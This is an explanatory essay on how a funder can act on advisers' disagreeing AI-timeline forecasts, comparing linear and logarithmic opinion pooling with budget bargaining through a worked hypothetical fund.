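# Pooling or Bargaining: How a Funder Can Act When Its Advisers Disagree About AI Timelines

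## The decision a funder faces when its advisers disagree about AI timelines

Some foundations fund work on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and of other catastrophes such as pandemics. Much of that work takes years to produce results, and how much good it does depends on whether AI has transformed the world by then. The foundations' advisers disagree about when that will happen, sometimes by decades, but a foundation still has to choose its grants. It can merge its advisers' probabilities into one forecast and base its grants on that, or it can divide the money between the groups that disagree and let them make deals with each other.

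### What a timeline is

Transformative AI is AI capable enough to change civilization, for instance by doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. The philosopher Toby Ord uses roughly this threshold in his 2026 essay for Forethought, *Broad Timelines*, because plans that mature after that point are likely to be heavily disrupted. A timeline is a person's probability distribution over the year in which transformative AI arrives, though people also use the word for forecasts of other AI milestones.

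Write T for the year of arrival. A timeline then gives, for every year t, the person's credence (the probability that a person gives to a claim) that T falls in year t or earlier:

F(t) = P(T ≤ t)

The median is the year when F reaches 50%. An 80% interval runs from the year F reaches 10% to the year it reaches 90%. F may never reach 100%, because a person can think transformative AI might never come.

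People usually quote a timeline as a single year, which leaves out most of the probability distribution. Ord's example is a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit. Kokotajlo forecast when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely single year was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030, and the 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. The forecast gave a 28% chance of arrival during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that and 24% later. A planner who heard "2030" and prepared only for the next term would have ignored 65% of the probability.

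### How far apart informed people stand

Forecasts are hard to compare because forecasters have different events in mind. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists six events that a timeline can refer to, from an AI system having some particular capability to everyone's death. The AI Futures Project uses two milestones of the first kind. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) as existing roughly when a company would rather fire all its human researchers and keep its AI than employ the world's best researchers with no AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI and Ord's example of a person with long timelines, forecasts when remote work will be fully automated. Other forecasts concern superintelligent AI, which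 usually means AI that can do roughly everything better than people can. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026), a November 2026 article for the news outlet Defense One, reported that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | SAR | Likely during 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development by much |
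| Mowshowitz | SAR | Somewhat under 50% for 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Experts, in Croxton | Superintelligent AI | Possibly as soon as 2027 |
| Ord, in Forethought | Transformative AI | Median 2038; 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away |
| Erdil, in Forethought | Full automation of remote work | Median 2045 |

Different definitions explain some of this gap, but not all of it. Ord shows forecasts from 2023 in which Kokotajlo, Erdil and the researcher Ajeya Cotra answered the same question, about when AI would be able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were still very different, although the three distributions overlapped a good deal. Some people are far more sceptical than Erdil. A commenter on the January 2026 forum post *I don't think the probability of AGI this year is above 10%* put the chance of artificial general intelligence before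 the end of 2035 at much less than 1 in 10,000. One forum comment is weak evidence of what informed people think, but a foundation could easily have an adviser who agrees with it.

The short end of the range has moved quickly. On September 30, 2026, Kokotajlo (2026) guessed in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* that AI companies had about a 50% chance of automating the whole AI research process by the end of 2028. Six weeks later, Kokotajlo co-wrote the update that calls SAR likely in 2027. The main new evidence in between was a report by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that this meant a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. In their most aggressive model less than three months earlier,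 the chance of such a speed-up by November 2026 was under 4%.

Others changed their timelines much less after reading the same report. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR measured the automation of AI research, while people with long timelines mostly doubt the next step, from SAR to TED-AI. They think that step depends on things that faster AI research does not supply, such as data from other fields. Tadepalli also doubts how much of the speed-up comes from AI. Anthropic has probably given its researchers more computing power for experiments too, and its staff's estimates of how much AI speeds up their work look inflated. OpenAI asked its researchers how much computing power or how many colleagues they would give up to keep the best current models. Tadepalli calculates from their answers that AI speeds up research labor by a factor of about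 1.3, whereas earlier calculations had assumed 7. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts with data from inside the companies. Extrapolations from METR's benchmark put the length of tasks that AI can finish with 80% reliability at 33 times what OpenAI found in its internal work and 41 times what Google found.

New evidence does not reliably bring the two sides together, at least not quickly, because each side has its own model of how AI progress works and updates differently on the same report. A foundation also can't simply look up which experts to trust. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, covers five kinds of expert and finds none of their forecasts especially reliable.

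Individual advisers are also likely to be quite uncertain themselves. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report on a group of experts who answer repeated rounds of forecasting questions. They found that the experts' own uncertainty and their disagreement with one another each made up about half of the total variation in the forecasts. That figure covers all the panel's questions, only some of which are about arrival dates. If the split is similar for timelines, a funder that resolved every disagreement among its advisers would still face about half of its original uncertainty.

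### What the date does to a grant

Consider a grant for a book on AI policy. Ord reckons that a book needs about five years to have a real effect, counting the planning, the writing, the publisher's delays and a year or more for readers to absorb it. Suppose the book does an amount of good V if it has its effect before transformative AI arrives, and none if it comes too late. With d as the year in which it takes effect, its expected value is

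V × (1 − F(d))

Ord gives transformative AI about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years, so the book keeps 80% of its value. If an adviser puts that chance at 80%, the book keeps only 20%. Even if the two agreed about the author, the topic and the readership, Ord would value the grant four times as highly as the adviser would. The same arithmetic applies to a PhD scholarship or a grant to found a new research field.

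A grant can also lose value if AI comes late. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause on frontier AI development, followed by an international agreement. A foundation that shares this aim might pay lawyers for a year to draft terms that today's leading AI companies could sign. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, the draft will be addressed to the right companies, and the US president will probably be the same. If it arrives in 2035, Ord expects a different world, in which other companies may lead, China may have caught up or pulled ahead in chips, and voters may feel strongly about AI after years of job losses. Most of the clauses would then need rewriting, though some of the draft might still be useful as a precedent.

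AI timelines also affect the value of grants that address other risks. Suppose a foundation funds a stockpile of reusable respirators for a severe pandemic, which is ready at the start of 2029 and lasts twenty years. Transformative AI might bring vaccines within days of an outbreak, so the foundation counts only the protection it gets before such AI arrives. Arrival at the end of 2031 leaves three years of protection, and arrival at the end of 2045 leaves seventeen, so each year of protection costs more than five times as much in the first case. An adviser could instead argue that powerful AI will make dangerous pathogens easier to build, in which case the respirators matter most after it arrives. The grant's value depends on the arrival date in both cases, but whether a later date raises or lowers that value depends on how the adviser expects AI to affect biology.

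### Two methods, two questions

The first method is pooling. The funder asks each adviser for a timeline, gives each adviser a weight (a share of influence), and combines the timelines into one distribution. It then calculates each grant's expected value by multiplying the good the grant would do for each possible arrival year by the pooled probability of that year and adding up the results. The funder chooses the set of grants with the highest total. Ord's argument for holding a broad distribution when experts persistently disagree lends some support to this method. After pooling, the advisers' separate opinions play no further part, and an adviser who thinks the pooled forecast is absurd has no money to act on a different one.

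In bargaining, the funder sorts its advisers into timeline camps, whose members have timelines close to one another's and far from the other camp's, and gives each camp a budget in proportion to its weight. Each camp spends according to its own probabilities, so the camps never have to agree on a joint probability. They may also trade. One camp can give up something it thinks nearly worthless in return for something it wants, and if the other camp has the opposite opinion of the two things, each judges itself better off. If the talks fail, each camp does what it can with its own budget. In 2018, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy described a related method for dividing capital between worldviews, which are hard-to-test bundles of beliefs, values and methods.

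People who argue for one method over the other are often judging them by different standards. One is whether the method leads the funder to the spending that turns out to do the most good, which depends on when transformative AI arrives, if it ever does. The other is whether the advisers stay, tell the funder what they really believe, and keep to decisions they opposed. A method can do well by one standard and badly by the other. For example, a pooled forecast could be excellent and still lead some advisers to leave because their projects are never funded. Separate budgets could keep all the advisers content for a decade while half the money follows a forecast that was wrong from the start.

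How much each question matters depends on who the funder is. A single donor with paid advisers can overrule them all, and will mostly care about accuracy. A fund that collects money from many donors, any of whom can leave, has to consider the second question before it spends anything.

### A fund with two camps

A hypothetical fund has $100 million to spend on two kinds of project. Fast work is useful only if transformative AI arrives by the end of 2031, five years from now, and slow work is useful only if it arrives later. Real projects seldom divide this cleanly, as the respirator example shows, but the split simplifies the arithmetic.

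The fund's advisers form two camps of equal weight. Camp A puts the probability of transformative AI by the end of 2031 at 80%, and camp B puts it at 10%. We assume the camps share the same values and the same opinion of every project, so they disagree only about the date.

| | Chance that fast work pays off | Chance that slow work pays off |
|---|---|---|
| Camp A | 80% | 20% |
| Camp B | 10% | 90% |

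The fund and the percentages are fictional, but some real people hold similar views. Someone who gives TED-AI a 65% chance of arriving before 2028 could easily give transformative AI an 80% chance of arriving by the end of 2031. Ord's estimate of about 1 in 5 for the next five years is closer to camp B's, and someone with Erdil's median of 2045 might be closer still.

Camp A thinks a dollar of fast work is four times as likely to prove useful as a dollar of slow work, while camp B thinks a dollar of slow work is nine times as likely to prove useful as a dollar of fast work. If either camp controlled $100 million alone, how it spent the money would also depend on how much good each kind of work does when it proves useful, and on how quickly the good projects of each kind run out.

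## The case for pooling: one distribution, one budget

A funder with no forecast of its own has two numbers to go on, 80% from camp A and 10% from camp B. Supporters of pooling treat each number as evidence. If both camps are well informed and have studied the question, each has a reason to doubt its own number, because the other camp reached such a different one. On this view, the funder should combine the two numbers into one probability and use it to allocate the whole $100 million.

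### Disagreement as evidence

*In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis 2017) argues for a strong version of this idea with an example. Adam and Beatrice are equally good at identifying trees and have heard all of each other's arguments, but Adam is 80% confident that a particular tree is an oak and Beatrice is 40% confident. Oliver knows nothing about the tree except these two numbers and that Adam and Beatrice are equally reliable. With no reason to favor either of them, he minimizes his expected error by answering 60%, and over thousands of similar disputes he would do better this way than by always siding with Adam or always with Beatrice. Lewis then argues that Adam and Beatrice should also move to 60%, because they too know that each is as likely as the other to be the one who is wrong.

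The funder's case is easier than Adam's because the funder is in Oliver's position. The entry on disagreement in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy covers several objections to splitting the difference, but they mostly defend people who already have an opinion. Peter van Inwagen argues that a person can have an insight they can't pass on to anyone else. Thomas Kelly argues that a belief is only a placeholder for the evidence behind it, so someone who has already weighed that evidence would count it twice by also counting another person's belief. These arguments might justify a member of camp A in staying at 80%, but they don't help the funder choose between the camps. Members of both camps can claim a private insight, and a funder that hasn't weighed the evidence itself can't count it twice. A foundation president who has followed AI for ten years is less like Oliver and would have to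 take the objections more seriously.

Oliver's answer also depends on Adam and Beatrice being equally reliable. If one of them were the better judge, Lewis would move the answer toward that person. But the funder needs a reason independent of the dispute to favor one camp, so it can't trust camp B less just because 10% looks too low. The philosopher Alvin Goldman suggests that outsiders look at how each side answers the other's arguments, what other experts think, and each side's interests and track record.

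Cotra, then a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, described a choice of this kind in a January 2025 forum comment. Cotra deferred heavily on timelines to the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt and to engineers at METR and Redwood Research, who understood the conceptual arguments and worked with the newest AI systems. Employees of AI companies had even more hands-on experience, but Cotra trusted them less because they seemed less rigorous about the arguments and some had a record of predicting artificial general intelligence too early. If a funder can find no reasons like these to trust some advisers more than others, equal weights are a sensible default.

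### Ord's broad timeline

In *Broad Timelines*, Ord applies the same reasoning to AI and concludes that people should respond to lasting disagreement among experts with a broad distribution over arrival dates. To hold a narrow range of years, someone has to believe that their peers hardly ever see the question more clearly than they do, but peers by definition do so about half the time. Many of the experts who disagree also come from different fields, and no one person is well placed to judge all of their evidence and rules of thumb. Ord's other reason is that the experts' own distributions are already broad, including those of people known for short timelines.

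Ord says a person could do much worse than adopt a mixture of the 2023 forecasts by Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil. To make the mixture, the funder averages the probabilities that the three forecasters gave to each year. Ord offers this as a decent shortcut and doesn't claim it is the best possible forecast.

A mixture gives weight to each forecast instead of settling on a date between them. The philosopher David Christensen imagines two friends who divide a restaurant bill in their heads. One calculates a share of $43 and the other $45. If they have been equally reliable in the past, each should now think $43 and $45 about equally likely, but neither has any reason to believe the share is $44. In the same way, a funder that mixes a forecast centered on 2030 with one centered on 2045 should plan for both early and late arrival, not for arrival in 2037. Lewis adds that when experts fall into separate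 camps, the positions in between may be less plausible than either camp's.

Ord also warns against treating uncertainty as permission to choose a convenient forecast. A mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't plan as if it won't, even though "no eruption" is a credible forecast. A foundation would make the same mistake if it followed whichever camp best suited the grants it already wanted to make. Waiting for the camps to agree won't help either, since Ord expects the disagreement to last until transformative AI is nearly here.

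### Combining 80% and 10%

Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, defines the two most common ways of combining forecasts. The linear pool is the weighted arithmetic mean of the probabilities. Write p for the pooled probability that transformative AI arrives by the end of 2031, and w for each camp's weight, with the weights adding to one:

p = w_A × p_A + w_B × p_B = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45

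The logarithmic pool averages the logarithms of the odds instead. For a yes-or-no question, the odds are the probability of yes divided by the probability of no:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w_A × ln(p_A / (1 − p_A)) + w_B × ln(p_B / (1 − p_B))

With equal weights, this means multiplying the two odds and taking the square root. Camp A's odds are 0.8/0.2 = 4, and camp B's are 0.1/0.9 = 1/9. Their product is 4/9, and its square root is 2/3. Odds of 2/3 correspond to a probability of 2/5, or 40%.

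Neyman works with log-odds because they measure the strength of evidence. New evidence adds to or subtracts from a person's log-odds according to its strength, so the logarithmic pool in effect averages the advisers' evidence. The weights matter about as much as the formula. If the fund gave camp A twice as much weight as camp B, the linear pool would rise to 57% and the logarithmic pool to 55%. Forecasters disagree about which pool is better, but the fund can plan its spending with each number and see how much the choice changes the result.

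### From a probability to a budget

Let x be the number of millions that the fund spends on fast work, which leaves 100 − x for slow work. Suppose that returns diminish logarithmically, so that each doubling of the money for one kind of work adds the same amount of good. Fast work then does f × ln(x) of good in an early world, meaning one where transformative AI arrives by the end of 2031, and slow work does s × ln(100 − x) in a late world. The numbers f and s stand for the value of success in each. The expected value of the whole budget is

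p × f × ln(x) + (1 − p) × s × ln(100 − x)

This is highest when one more dollar would do the same expected good on either side, which happens when p × f / x equals (1 − p) × s / (100 − x). Solving for x gives

x = 100 × p × f / (p × f + (1 − p) × s)

If success is worth the same in both worlds, f and s cancel, and the fund spends on fast work in proportion to the probability of the fast world. That is $45 million with the linear pool and $40 million with the logarithmic pool. Camp A alone would spend $80 million on fast work, and camp B alone would spend $10 million.

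The formula also shows what the fund risks by following a single camp. With f = s, a 1% larger budget adds the same expected good whatever the probabilities are, so any bad split is equivalent to a budget cut. The table gives the size of that cut for three plans, first assuming that 80% was the right probability given the evidence, then assuming that 10% was.

| Spending on fast work | Equivalent cut if 80% was right | Equivalent cut if 10% was right |
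|---|---|---|
| $80 million (camp A's plan) | None | $68 million |
| $10 million (camp B's plan) | $74 million | None |
| $45 million (linear pool) | $23 million | $25 million |

Following one camp costs nothing if that camp is right and around $70 million if it is wrong, while the pooled plan costs about $25 million either way. A funder that thinks the camps equally likely to be right does better on average with the pooled plan.

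Under the pooled plan, the fund will still discover by January 2032 that about half of its money went to work that turned out to be useless. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord says people avoid long projects because they can already imagine feeling foolish if AI makes the work obsolete. He thinks that feeling doesn't show that starting the project was wrong in expectation, and that planners should maximize their impact instead of minimizing their regret.

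Spending changes much more abruptly if returns are constant, so that the hundredth million does as much good as the first. A dollar of fast work is then worth p × f and a dollar of slow work (1 − p) × s, and the fund should put everything into whichever is larger. Fast work wins when f is more than 1.22 times s under the linear pool, or more than 1.5 times s under the logarithmic pool. Suppose s = 1 and f = 1.4. Under the linear pool, fast work is worth 0.45 × 1.4 = 0.63 and slow work 0.55, so all $100 million goes to fast work. Under the logarithmic pool, fast work is worth 0.4 × 1.4 = 0.56 and slow work 0.60, so it all goes to slow work.

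A difference of five percentage points can move the entire budget, but choosing the wrong option loses little expected value because the two options are so close in value. If 45% is right, a fund that chose slow work loses 13% of the expected value it could have had. If 40% is right, a fund that chose fast work loses 7%.

Constant returns are a problem for another part of Ord's advice, which is to hold a portfolio in which somebody is working on each plausible timeframe. A fund that maximizes expected value under a pooled distribution will hold such a portfolio only if returns diminish or it has a separate reason to spread its money.

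### What success is worth in early and late worlds

Some of Ord's critics accept the broad distribution but still want most people to work on short timelines, because they think f is much larger than s. Levin makes this argument in a 2026 post on the blog Multiplier, drawing on Greenblatt. If transformative AI is decades away, governments and many other funders will have time to take up the problem, so one foundation's money adds less. If it is close, a foundation already knows which companies will probably build it, with which techniques and under which political leaders, so it can aim its grants more precisely.

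Levin also suggests counting work in worlds before 2029 three times as much as work in 2029–2036 worlds, and work in worlds after 2036 a third as much. Levin adapted these weights from a 2024 internal survey by the grantmaker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) on a slightly different question, and warns that they may be "totally wrong".

We can apply Levin's multipliers to the running example. Greenblatt roughly agreed that 15% of the important decisions about AI will fall before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. If we treat those figures as arrival dates and spread the second period evenly over its four years, the multipliers make success by the end of 2031 worth about 3.2 times as much as success afterwards. Someone who accepts the leverage argument might therefore use f = 3s, which raises spending on fast work to about $71 million with the linear pool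 and $67 million with the logarithmic pool.

In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord agrees that work on short timelines is more concrete and more neglected, and that it targets the period when society is least prepared. But Ord thinks the best long projects can overcome this disadvantage. If a five-year project would otherwise do ten times as much good as the alternative, it would still be the better choice even if the risk of AI coming first halved its expected value.

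Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) challenges the argument more directly by distinguishing researchers from funders. Experienced researchers who can start today probably have more leverage if AI comes soon. Funders probably have more if it comes around 2035, because new organizations take years to grow enough to use large sums well. If the transition is slower, funders might also be able to pay for large numbers of AI systems that can do research as well as humans and are still under human control.

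The note also gives each of its two authors' estimates of how good the future would be if humanity avoids a takeover by AI. On a scale where 1 is close to the best possible future, one author gave 0.21 if AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027 and 0.27 if that happens by the end of 2035. The other gave 0.044 and 0.068. Their absolute figures differ almost fivefold, but the spending formula uses only the ratio of f to s, which is fairly close for the two authors. The later date is better by a factor of 1.3 for the first and 1.5 for the second.

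That ratio is only one part of f and s, since a funder also has to estimate how much a dollar reduces the risk of takeover in each case. If we let these two dates stand for early and late worlds, and a dollar reduced the risk equally in both, the second author's figures would make f about 0.65 times s. The authors caution that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on a different day, could easily have put the short timeline first.

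| Value of f relative to s | Fast work, linear pool | Fast work, logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 (from one Forethought author's figures) | $35 million | $30 million |
| 1 | $45 million | $40 million |
| 3 (close to Levin's multipliers) | $71 million | $67 million |

The choice between the two pools shifts about $5 million, while the disagreement about leverage shifts more than $35 million. A funder with a week for the problem should probably spend most of it estimating f and s.

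The advisers will disagree about those values too, and the funder shouldn't average them separately from the probabilities. Suppose camp A thinks f = 3s, camp B thinks f = s, and both put the same value on s. If the funder averages the probabilities to get 45% and averages the values to get f = 2s, it will spend $62 million on fast work. If it multiplies each camp's probability by that camp's value before averaging, it will spend $69 million. The second calculation is right for a linear pool because it keeps each camp's probability paired with its value. The difference could matter in practice, since a person can easily hold both a short timeline and a high estimate of f, as Greenblatt does.

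Other funders' spending also affects the answer, because returns diminish with the total that everyone spends. Suppose other funders already give $300 million to fast work and $100 million to slow work, so this fund's $100 million brings the total to $500 million. If p is 45% and f = s, the ideal total for fast work is $225 million, which others have already exceeded, so the fund should put all its money into slow work. If f = 3s, the ideal total for fast work is about $355 million, so the fund should give it about $55 million. People who know the field disagree about its actual balance. Ord suspects that groups working on the AI transition have gone beyond hedging against early arrival and are betting on it, while Levin isn't sure that the field's allocation is far from the one the leverage estimates imply.

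### Advisers who share evidence or copy one another

Pooling works best when the advisers' mistakes are independent, so that they partly cancel out. Lewis points out that the error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of people, so the average of ten equally good guesses is about three times as accurate as a typical single guess. But if the errors of any two advisers have a correlation of 0.5, as they might if everyone relied on the same few benchmarks, the average of ten guesses still has 74% of the error of a single guess, and hiring more advisers would barely help.

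One advantage of overlapping evidence for the funder is that it makes averaging the right way to combine forecasts. Neyman illustrates this with a coin that could have any bias, all equally likely. Two experts each see one flip land heads, and each correctly puts the chance of heads on the next flip at 2/3. If they saw the same flip, the right combined answer is still 2/3, which either pool would give. If they saw different flips, the right answer is 3/4, because two heads are stronger evidence than one. Advisers on AI timelines mostly read the same published reports, so an average probably suits them fairly well. An adviser with inside knowledge of an AI company is more like an expert who saw a different flip, and an average would underuse what that adviser knows.

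Copying is a worse problem. Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, suspected that people were updating on each other's timelines as if they were independent, when most of the knowledge came from perhaps ten people. Clarke and McCaffary (2023), in *Deference on AI timelines*, then surveyed 91 users of two online forums. Apart from themselves, respondents named Cotra at least twice as often as anyone else they deferred to. The respondents were volunteers and probably not typical even of the forums' users. By January 2025 Cotra was deferring heavily to Greenblatt, and Levin basically defers to Greenblatt in a 2026 post. A foundation that consulted all three would get three forecasts that rest largely on Greenblatt's model.

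*In defence of epistemic modesty* gives an example of how large an error this can cause. Adam's own view is 80%, and Beatrice's and Charlie's are both 40%, so the correct average is 53%. But Beatrice hears Adam's number first and moves to 60%. Charlie, still at 40%, then averages that with Adam's 80% and Beatrice's 60% and gets 60%, which counts Adam's view one and a half times. If that were the probability of early arrival and f = s, Charlie would put $60 million into fast work instead of $53 million.

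The fund with two camps is partly protected against copied estimates, because each camp has half the weight however many members it has. Ten people in camp A who all copied Greenblatt would count no more than one. Copying between the camps would still distort the result. If camp B's own estimate was 2%, and its members raised it to 10% out of respect for camp A, the linear pool would be 45% instead of 41%, and camp A would have more than half the influence.

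Lewis's remedy is to ask each adviser for two numbers, one based only on their own judgment and one that also takes other people's opinions into account. The funder then pools only the first. This only partly solves the problem because, as a commenter on Clarke's 2022 post warned, the two numbers tend to become harder to keep separate over time. A funder can also ask its advisers whom they defer to, as Clarke recommends, and give those who name the same person one share of the weight between them.

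## Linear or logarithmic pooling

Once the funder has each camp's own estimate and has set the weights, it still has to choose a pooling formula. In the running example, the choice shifts only $5 million, but the two formulas can differ far more when one camp is nearly certain or when the fund asks about more than two periods.

### When one camp is nearly certain

Suppose camp A stays at 80% while camp B becomes more and more sceptical that transformative AI will arrive by the end of 2031.

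| Camp B's probability | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | 40% |
| 1% | 40.5% | 17% |
| 0.1% | 40% | 6% |
| 0.01% | 40% | 2% |

The linear pool can't fall below 40%, camp A's contribution to the average, but the logarithmic pool keeps falling as camp B's probability falls. A real fund could end up in the last row if some of its advisers agreed with the forum commenter who gave artificial general intelligence much less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of arriving by the end of 2035. If success is worth the same in both worlds, a fund split evenly between camp A and people like that commenter would spend $40 million on fast work with the linear pool and at most $2 million with the logarithmic pool.

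Supporters of the logarithmic pool think the linear pool wastes information here. To move from 1% to 0.1%, an adviser needs evidence that is about ten times more likely if AI comes late than if it comes early. The same evidence would move someone from 50% to 9%, but the linear pool barely changes when an adviser goes from 1% to 0.1%. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, finds this argument appealing in theory, but only for a funder that can take extreme forecasts at face value.

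*Average probabilities, not log odds*, a forum post defending the linear pool, points out that probabilities stop at 0 and 1 but log-odds have no limit, so one careless adviser can shift the result of a logarithmic pool by any amount. If camp B answers 0%, the pooled probability is 0% whatever camp A thinks. A very low number also doesn't always reflect strong evidence. In the post's example, one expert thinks a coin is fair and gives every possible sequence of 20 flips a chance of about 1 in a million. Another gives one particular sequence 10%. The first expert's probability for that sequence is far lower, but the second expert is claiming to know something remarkable about the coin. An adviser might likewise give transformative AI 0.1% because technological revolutions are rare, without having looked at AI at all.

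One commenter on the post gave the example of a lottery. If nine people put the chance of winning at 1 in 100 million and a tenth puts it at 1 in 10, the linear pool gives 1%, which makes the tickets look like a bargain, while the logarithmic pool gives about 1 in 20 million. Another commenter described how the same ten answers could come from a question about the chance of catching a virus with a certain genetic sequence. If nine people guessed from the sequence's length and the tenth looked it up in a database and found it in the virus that causes COVID-19, the tenth is right. The funder therefore has to know where the numbers came from before it can choose a formula.

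The choice also depends on what the forecast is for. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) matches each pool to a scoring rule, a formula for paying forecasters after the outcome is known. The linear pool goes with the quadratic rule, under which 1% and 0.1% are nearly the same forecast. The logarithmic pool goes with the logarithmic rule, which pays the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so 1% and 0.1% are very different forecasts.

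A fund with logarithmic returns and f = s is in effect scored by that second rule, because it spends in proportion to the probabilities and gains the logarithm of what it spent on the work that proves useful. Neyman and Roughgarden prove that the matching pool gives the largest guaranteed improvement over picking an adviser at random. In the running example, using the logarithmic pool instead of tossing a coin between the two camps' plans benefits the fund as much as a 41% larger budget would, in either world. Using the linear pool is equivalent to a 59% larger budget in an early world and a 30% larger one in a late world. A funder that thinks each camp equally likely to be right should still use the linear pool, which is very slightly better on average, while one that wants the best guarantee should use the logarithmic pool.

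### Evidence that arrives before or after pooling

The best-known theoretical argument for the logarithmic pool concerns new evidence. Suppose a report comes out, and both camps agree that it was three times as likely to appear if AI arrives early as if it doesn't. Each camp multiplies its odds by 3. Camp A's odds rise from 4 to 12, a probability of 92%, and camp B's rise from 1/9 to 1/3, a probability of 25%. The fund can pool the old probabilities and then update the result, or it can pool the camps' updated probabilities.

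| | Pool, then update | Update, then pool |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic pool | 67% | 67% |
| Linear pool | 71% | 59% |

A formula is externally Bayesian if it gives the same answer whether the funder pools the advisers' probabilities before or after updating on new evidence. The logarithmic pool has this property when its weights add to one, because evidence that triples both advisers' odds also triples the weighted geometric mean of those odds. According to *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015), the logarithmic pool is the only formula with this property among those that combine the probabilities of each outcome separately and then rescale the results.

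Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, give a practical reason to care about the order. If the order matters, whoever controls the release of the report can change the group's opinion, perhaps with the best intentions. With the linear pool and f = s, our fund would spend $71 million on fast work if the report came out after pooling and $59 million if it came out before. If camp A saw the report first, it would gain by withholding it until the fund had pooled. Camp B would have the same incentive to withhold a report that was three times as likely if AI comes late. That report would lower the pooled probability to 21% if released after pooling, but only to 30% if released before.

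This argument assumes that the camps agree on how strong the evidence is. Dietrich and List explicitly allow advisers to start from different probabilities but require them to interpret new information in the same way. People who disagree about AI timelines often interpret the same evidence differently. Lifland and colleagues, for example, drew a very different conclusion from METR's report on Anthropic than Tadepalli did. If camp A thinks a report is three times likelier in an early world than in a late one, and camp B thinks it is equally likely in both, the fund has no agreed update to apply after pooling. External Bayesianity applies to benchmark results that everyone interprets alike, but these probably cause less of the disagreement.

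Elkin and Pettigrew, in *Opinion Pooling* (2024), doubt that external Bayesianity is desirable. They imagine Daniel and Fang, two equally expert racegoers. Daniel thinks a horse called Sugar very probably won yesterday, and Fang thinks she very probably lost. The newspaper reports that she won. Daniel now has the better record, so he should get more weight in a forecast of today's race. But external Bayesianity requires the weights to stay the same after the news.

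A theorem by Howard Raiffa gives the size of the change. Each adviser's new weight is proportional to the old weight multiplied by the probability that the adviser gave to the evidence, E, before it arrived:

new w_A = w_A × P_A(E) / (w_A × P_A(E) + w_B × P_B(E))

Suppose the report had a 0.6 chance of appearing if AI comes early and a 0.2 chance if it comes late. The camps' probabilities for the report were

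- camp A: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.52
- camp B: 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.24

Camp A's weight therefore rises from 50% to 0.52/0.76, or 68%, and camp B's falls to 32%. If the fund pools the updated probabilities of 92% and 25% with these weights, it gets 71%, the same as if it had pooled first and then updated. A funder gets inconsistent answers from the linear pool only if it leaves the weights unchanged.

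Whether the funder should change the weights depends on what they represent. If a weight is the funder's probability that a camp has the right model, it should change when one camp predicts events better than the others. If it represents something else, such as the share of the money that each camp's donors gave, a good prediction is no reason to change it. A fund that has promised its camps permanently equal weights therefore has a reason to prefer the logarithmic pool.

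### One forecast, divided in different ways

*Average probabilities, not log odds* also gives the simplest argument for the linear pool. Suppose one camp has the right model, the other's forecast adds nothing useful, and the funder thinks each camp is equally likely to be right. Averaging the camps' probabilities then follows from the law of total probability, for any number of periods.

When there are more than two outcomes, the probability that a logarithmic pool gives to one of them can depend on how the others are divided. Elkin and Pettigrew give the example of two forecasters who both put the chance of a dry day at 50%. If the only options are rain and no rain, the pooled chance of a dry day is also 50%. But the forecasters disagree about whether any rain would be heavy or light, so pooling their forecasts for heavy rain, light rain and no rain raises the chance of a dry day above 50%,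 even though neither has learned anything new about the weather.

The effect can be much larger with timelines. Take two camps more extreme than A and B, and divide the future into early (by the end of 2031), middle (2032–2040) and late (after 2040 or never).

| | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-timeline camp | 80% | 19% | 1% |
| Long-timeline camp | 1% | 19% | 80% |
| Linear pool | 40.5% | 19% | 40.5% |
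| Logarithmic pool | 24% | 52% | 24% |

The last row is calculated by multiplying the two camps' probabilities for each period, taking the square root, and rescaling the results to add to one. The square roots are 0.089 for early, 0.190 for middle and 0.089 for late. They add up to 0.369, and dividing by that total raises the middle period to 0.52, even though both camps give it only 19%.

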